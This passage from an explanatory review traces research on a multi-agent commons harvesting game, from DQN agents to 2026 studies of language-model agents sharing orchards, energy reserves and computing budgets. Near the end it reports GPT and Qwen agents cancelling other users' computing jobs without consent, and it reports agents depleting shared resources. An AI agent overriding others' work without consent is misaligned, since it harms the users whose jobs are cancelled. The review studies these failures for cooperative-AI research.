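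The review also defends learning agents as models of human cognition. Like people, they learn skills gradually and have a limited view of their surroundings, and researchers can compare their behaviour with that of people playing the same game. But the time scales are very different. The DQN agents began to recover after about 1,500 episodes, which would take a person 100 hours at four minutes a round. The student participants in the 2010 experiment played for 24 minutes, though they already knew how to steer an avatar, while the agents began by moving at random. A few rounds without improvement cannot show that people would never improve, especially since real fishers have whole careers to learn.

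Perolat and colleagues knew that their agents cannot bargain, build a consensus, reason about one another's thoughts or appeal to an official. They argued that if such agents sometimes solve the problem anyway, and non-human organisms do too, then trial and error "may sometimes be sufficient". The example of other organisms is weaker than it looks, because natural selection could have produced their solutions without any individual learning. The same reviewer doubted that the link to human cognition made sense in such a simplified model, and objected to a sentence, absent from the published version, suggesting that simple adaptation matters more than researchers had appreciated.

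The claim holds as a statement about what is possible, since some DQN agents did restore their harvest without negotiating, using an easy way to remove one another. It has little support so far as an account of how people manage a commons. The model reproduces the failure of silent human players, but the people who succeeded did so by talking or under a property rule. Trial and error played some part in that too, since Janssen and Ostrom's newcomers needed an extra round to get their arrangements right, but they were improving an agreement. To test the claim on people, an experimenter would have to give silent players a time-out beam and many hours of practice, and the experiments by Janssen, Ostrom and their colleagues provided neither.

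## What has later research built on the model, and what does it mean for cooperation among AI systems?

Most later work on the commons game has tried to prevent the collapse, at first by giving learning agents different rewards. More recently, researchers have tested language models in similar situations to see whether they do better.

### Envy, guilt and fines

A year after the original paper, Hughes and colleagues, three of whom had co-written it, put five agents in a version of the game called Harvest. The agents learned with A3C, a policy-gradient method. Their beam imposed a fine instead of a time-out. A hit subtracted 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the shooter's, while a miss carried no penalty. One hit therefore reduced the group's total reward by the value of 51 apples, but the target stayed on the map and could keep harvesting.

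Ordinary A3C agents failed to harvest sustainably under these rules. This experiment is close to the test that a reviewer of the 2017 paper suggested, and its result fits the original explanation for the recovery. But the confirmation is weak because the learning algorithm, number of agents and regrowth rates also differed.

Hughes and colleagues then changed the agents' rewards. They borrowed a model of inequity aversion from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike having less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike having more. Agent *i* learns from the reward

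$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\, 0)$$

where *rᵢ* is its ordinary reward, *N* is the number of agents and *eⱼ* is a running total of agent *j*'s rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. Without the running total, an agent would seem to be ahead of everyone at the moment it ate an apple and level with them a step later. The term with α penalises an agent for being behind, and the term with β penalises it for being ahead. The researchers loosely compare the two to envy and guilt. Their best results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

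Suppose an agent has a running total of 2, one rival has 10 and the other three have 2 each. The agent's envy penalty is 5 × 8 / 4 = 10 at every step. If it fines the leader, its own total drops to 1 and the leader's to −40, and its envy and guilt penalties together are about 4.3. The agent gives up 1 but immediately reduces its penalty by about 5.7, so it benefits from the fine.

A single envious agent among the five could make the harvest sustainable by fining those that overharvested. Agents probably learn more easily from fines than from depletion, because a fine comes soon after the overharvesting, while the damage from a stripped patch comes much later and falls on everyone. The fining worked only if the envy signal arrived when the overharvesting happened.

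Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, even when all five agents had it. It worked much better in Cleanup, a second game in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. Envy did not help in Cleanup, since fining an agent does not make cleaning more attractive.

The envious agents preserved the apples, but the group lost so much reward to fines that Hughes and colleagues called the result "grossly inefficient". They noted that people in laboratory games also spend heavily on punishment.

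### Agents that cannot see each other's rewards

An inequity-averse agent needs to know every other agent's reward, which it could rarely find out outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent estimate the others' rewards instead. The agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then uses the same predictor for the others. If it has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1, it assumes that another agent eating an apple also receives 1. Each agent still receives the others' observations and actions during training, which is also unrealistic.

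The researchers trained seven PPO agents in Commons Harvest, with the same fines as in Harvest. The most successful agents that could not see others' rewards were benevolent (they valued the others' gains as well as their own) rather than inequity-averse. They earned twice as much in total as plain PPO agents and on average ate their apples four times later in the episode. Benevolent agents that could see the true rewards earned even more, but almost all the extra went to one agent.

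The same study included the inequity-averse learner of Hughes and colleagues, with access to true rewards. Its groups ended with an average total of −1,935, about what a group would get if it ate no apples and took 38 hits. Mohamed and colleagues report that these agents harvested almost nothing or fired at one another. Envy can therefore protect the apples in one setup and do far more harm than good in another. The two studies used different algorithms, group sizes and penalty weights, and neither shows which of these differences matters.

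### Reputation

Wu and Silva gave reputations to ten DQN agents, whereas the 2017 agents could not tell one another apart. An agent's opinion of another falls if it sees the other eat one of the last two apples in view or tag an agent in good standing. Its opinion rises if it sees the other leave one of those apples alone. Tagging an agent with a bad reputation carries no penalty. Agents can share their opinions, and each agent receives its own reputation, a number between −1 and 1, as extra reward at every step.

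Without reputations, the average harvest peaked near 67 apples per agent and fell to about 50. The researchers report no recovery over more than 5,000 training episodes, so DQN agents do not always recover either. With reputations, agents collected more than 110 apples each. Sharing opinions across the whole population gave the largest and most sustainable harvest but lowered equality, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone. Sharing them only with nearby agents kept most of the benefit without lowering equality.

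The agents still had the time-out beam, but a smaller effective population cannot explain these results, because the groups with reputations were more peaceful and more productive than the group without reputations.

However, a perfect reputation was worth up to 1,000 in reward over a 1,000-step episode, about nine times what an agent earned from apples. The researchers also wrote the rules for good conduct. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to follow a conservation norm when they are heavily rewarded for it, which is much easier than developing one themselves.

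### A standard test with unfamiliar partners

These studies all tested agents with the partners they had trained with. A group can do well under those conditions because its members have adapted to one another's habits. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues therefore built a suite of more than 80 tests with unfamiliar partners, presented in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). They compare the problem to that facing a maker of self-driving cars, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

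Agents first train on a game for as long as their designers like. Testers then put them in the same game with background agents they did not train with, and score the tested agents' average reward with no further learning. The tested agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. Another kind of test fills every place in the game with copies of one policy, to find out what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

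The suite has three versions of the 2017 game. In Commons Harvest: Open, sixteen agents share a map without defensible rooms. Closed puts the apples in rooms that one agent can defend, while Partnership uses rooms that take two agents to defend. Both build on the earlier experiments with walls, but in Partnership each agent also has to rely on its partner to guard the entrance and not overharvest.

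Regrowth rates also vary between versions of the game, which makes their scores hard to compare. Each entry is the chance per step that an apple grows back:

| Apples within radius 2 | 2017 commons game | Harvest (2018) | Commons Harvest (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Apples regrow more slowly in Harvest than in the original model at some densities and faster at one. In Commons Harvest, they regrow more slowly at every density. A bare spot there with a single apple nearby takes an average of 1,000 steps to regrow, which is a whole episode, so a nearly stripped patch is effectively lost for the rest of the episode.

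To estimate the best possible score on each test, the researchers trained selfish agents directly on it. In the Open version, these specialists did not always get the highest score, because the game requires restraint. With unfamiliar partners, agents rewarded for the whole group's harvest did worse than selfish agents across the suite, although they did better in Cleanup. In some games they had met only cooperators during training, so uncooperative partners could exploit them.

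### Language models in the orchard

Language models can read the rules of such games, reason about them and keep notes, so they do not have to learn from nothing. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which Leibo also co-authored, tested eight models on new versions of Cleanup and Commons Harvest. Five copies of one model play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. They cannot talk, and they have to discover hidden rules, such as which colours of apple are worth most and how ripeness affects regrowth. Each agent carries its own lessons from one trial to the next.

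Every team ate all its apples before the trial ended. The GPT models and the open-source models stripped the orchard early in every trial and did not improve with experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept it productive for much longer because its agents realized they should wait for apples to regrow. Their orchard lasted longest in the second trial, then ran out sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, almost all of them had concluded that restraint was not worthwhile, and one noted, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

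Guo and colleagues also mixed five different models in one game. In the Cleanup version, the Claude agent kept cleaning the river while two others almost stopped. The group did well, but the Claude agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the Harvest version, it soon stopped limiting its harvest, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for the other models. One agent can clean the river for everyone, but if it leaves an apple on the tree, another agent can take it. The lone envious agent in the 2018 study had protected the apples by fining the others, not by eating less itself.

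With only three sets of hidden rules per model, the ranking of the models is uncertain. The depletion itself was universal.

*Draining the Energy Commons* tests when depletion begins. Four copies of a model act as households that draw on a shared energy reserve, which refills according to Schaefer's formula. The agents cannot communicate. The researchers prompted each one to maintain its own electricity supply, but also warned that heavy use can reduce future capacity for everyone. Together the households need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round from the reserve. The researchers varied only the reserve's peak refill rate, from 13.75 kWh per round down to 9.17, and ran each of three models ten times per setting.

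They measured how far the reserve was, on average, below the level at which it refills fastest. A gap of 0.5 means the reserve was at half that level.

| Peak refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The agents preserved the reserve as long as it could meet their whole demand, so they had no general tendency to drain it. In the scarcest setting, they nearly emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. The initial shortfall in that setting was less than half a kWh per household, out of a nightly demand of 10 kWh, and households could switch off some of their demand.

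Self-interest alone does not explain the depletion. By the researchers' approximate calculation, purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 percent of the one before, but at 90 percent they would drain it about as badly as the language models did. Asking the models to reason for longer reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not help the other two. All three are small or older models, so the exact figures may not apply to the best current ones.

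### One agent for each user

Each agent in these games works for itself, but deployed agents usually work for people, and several people's agents may need the same computing budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user has a separate agent, using five models and 77 scenarios. The tasks were chosen so that one agent could handle them, which meant that poor results would reflect poor coordination rather than a lack of skill.

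The teams did worse in all four of the study's environments. In one, between 4 and 16 researchers share a budget too small for all their computing jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible value when they could message one another and 7 percent when they couldn't, while a coordinator running the same model achieved 64 percent. In a clinic with a full calendar, however, Opus 5 teams achieved 81 percent without direct messages and 69.5 percent with them, though the teams without messages could still read shared patient notes. The human experiments with chat are therefore a poor guide to whether communication will help AI agents.

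In the computing environment, the main problem was inactivity rather than overuse. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. When they added a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, also above the coordinator. Separate agents therefore do not necessarily do worse, but the remedy depends on the setting, and agents that meet by chance may have no lead.

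Another weakness of groups of copies is that they tend to respond alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services or waited, and left capacity unused. For two of the models, the group result changed markedly when each agent received a different number as an extra input instead of all nine receiving the same one, although the agents chose each service about equally often in both cases. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents kept avoiding the quieter of two roads after a shared warning, while human participants spread out more. The 2017 agents each learned from their own experience, so their failure did not depend on responding alike.

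### From the gridworld to deployed agents

Cooperative AI is a research field that aims to help AI systems and people reach outcomes that are better for all of them. Allan Dafoe and seven colleagues set out an agenda for the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Two of the seven, Leibo and Graepel, had worked on the 2017 model. Leibo and Hughes also contributed to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report led by Lewis Hammond for the Cooperative AI Foundation. *Draining the Energy Commons* draws on the 2025 report for the point that conflict, collusion and miscoordination can cause harm that tests of single agents may miss.

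The commons game is an early example of that, since its agents got better at harvesting while the group's harvest collapsed. The comparison with a coordinator is better evidence about deployed systems, because the model and task stay the same and only the number of agents sharing the work changes.

Unlike the Claude agents in the orchard, the 2017 agents had to learn by trial and error that apples run out, so the 2017 model leaves open whether better-informed agents would avoid the collapse. Knowing how apples regrow removes one cause of overuse, but agents can still have an incentive to take them before others do. The Claude agents understood regrowth and still depleted the orchard, because they expected the others to take whatever they left.

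The time-out beam has no general counterpart either. An agent working for one user can shut out another user's agent only if the system permits it. The closest case is the shared computing budget, where agents could cancel or shrink one another's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents often did so without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode depending on the model, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually achieved more total value than others of the same scenario, much as the 2017 harvest recovered when agents began removing one another. This is only a correlation, but a developer who measured only completed work could easily come to prefer agents that cancel other people's jobs. Separate measures of equality and peace, like those in the 2017 paper, would help show the harm to users whose jobs were cancelled.
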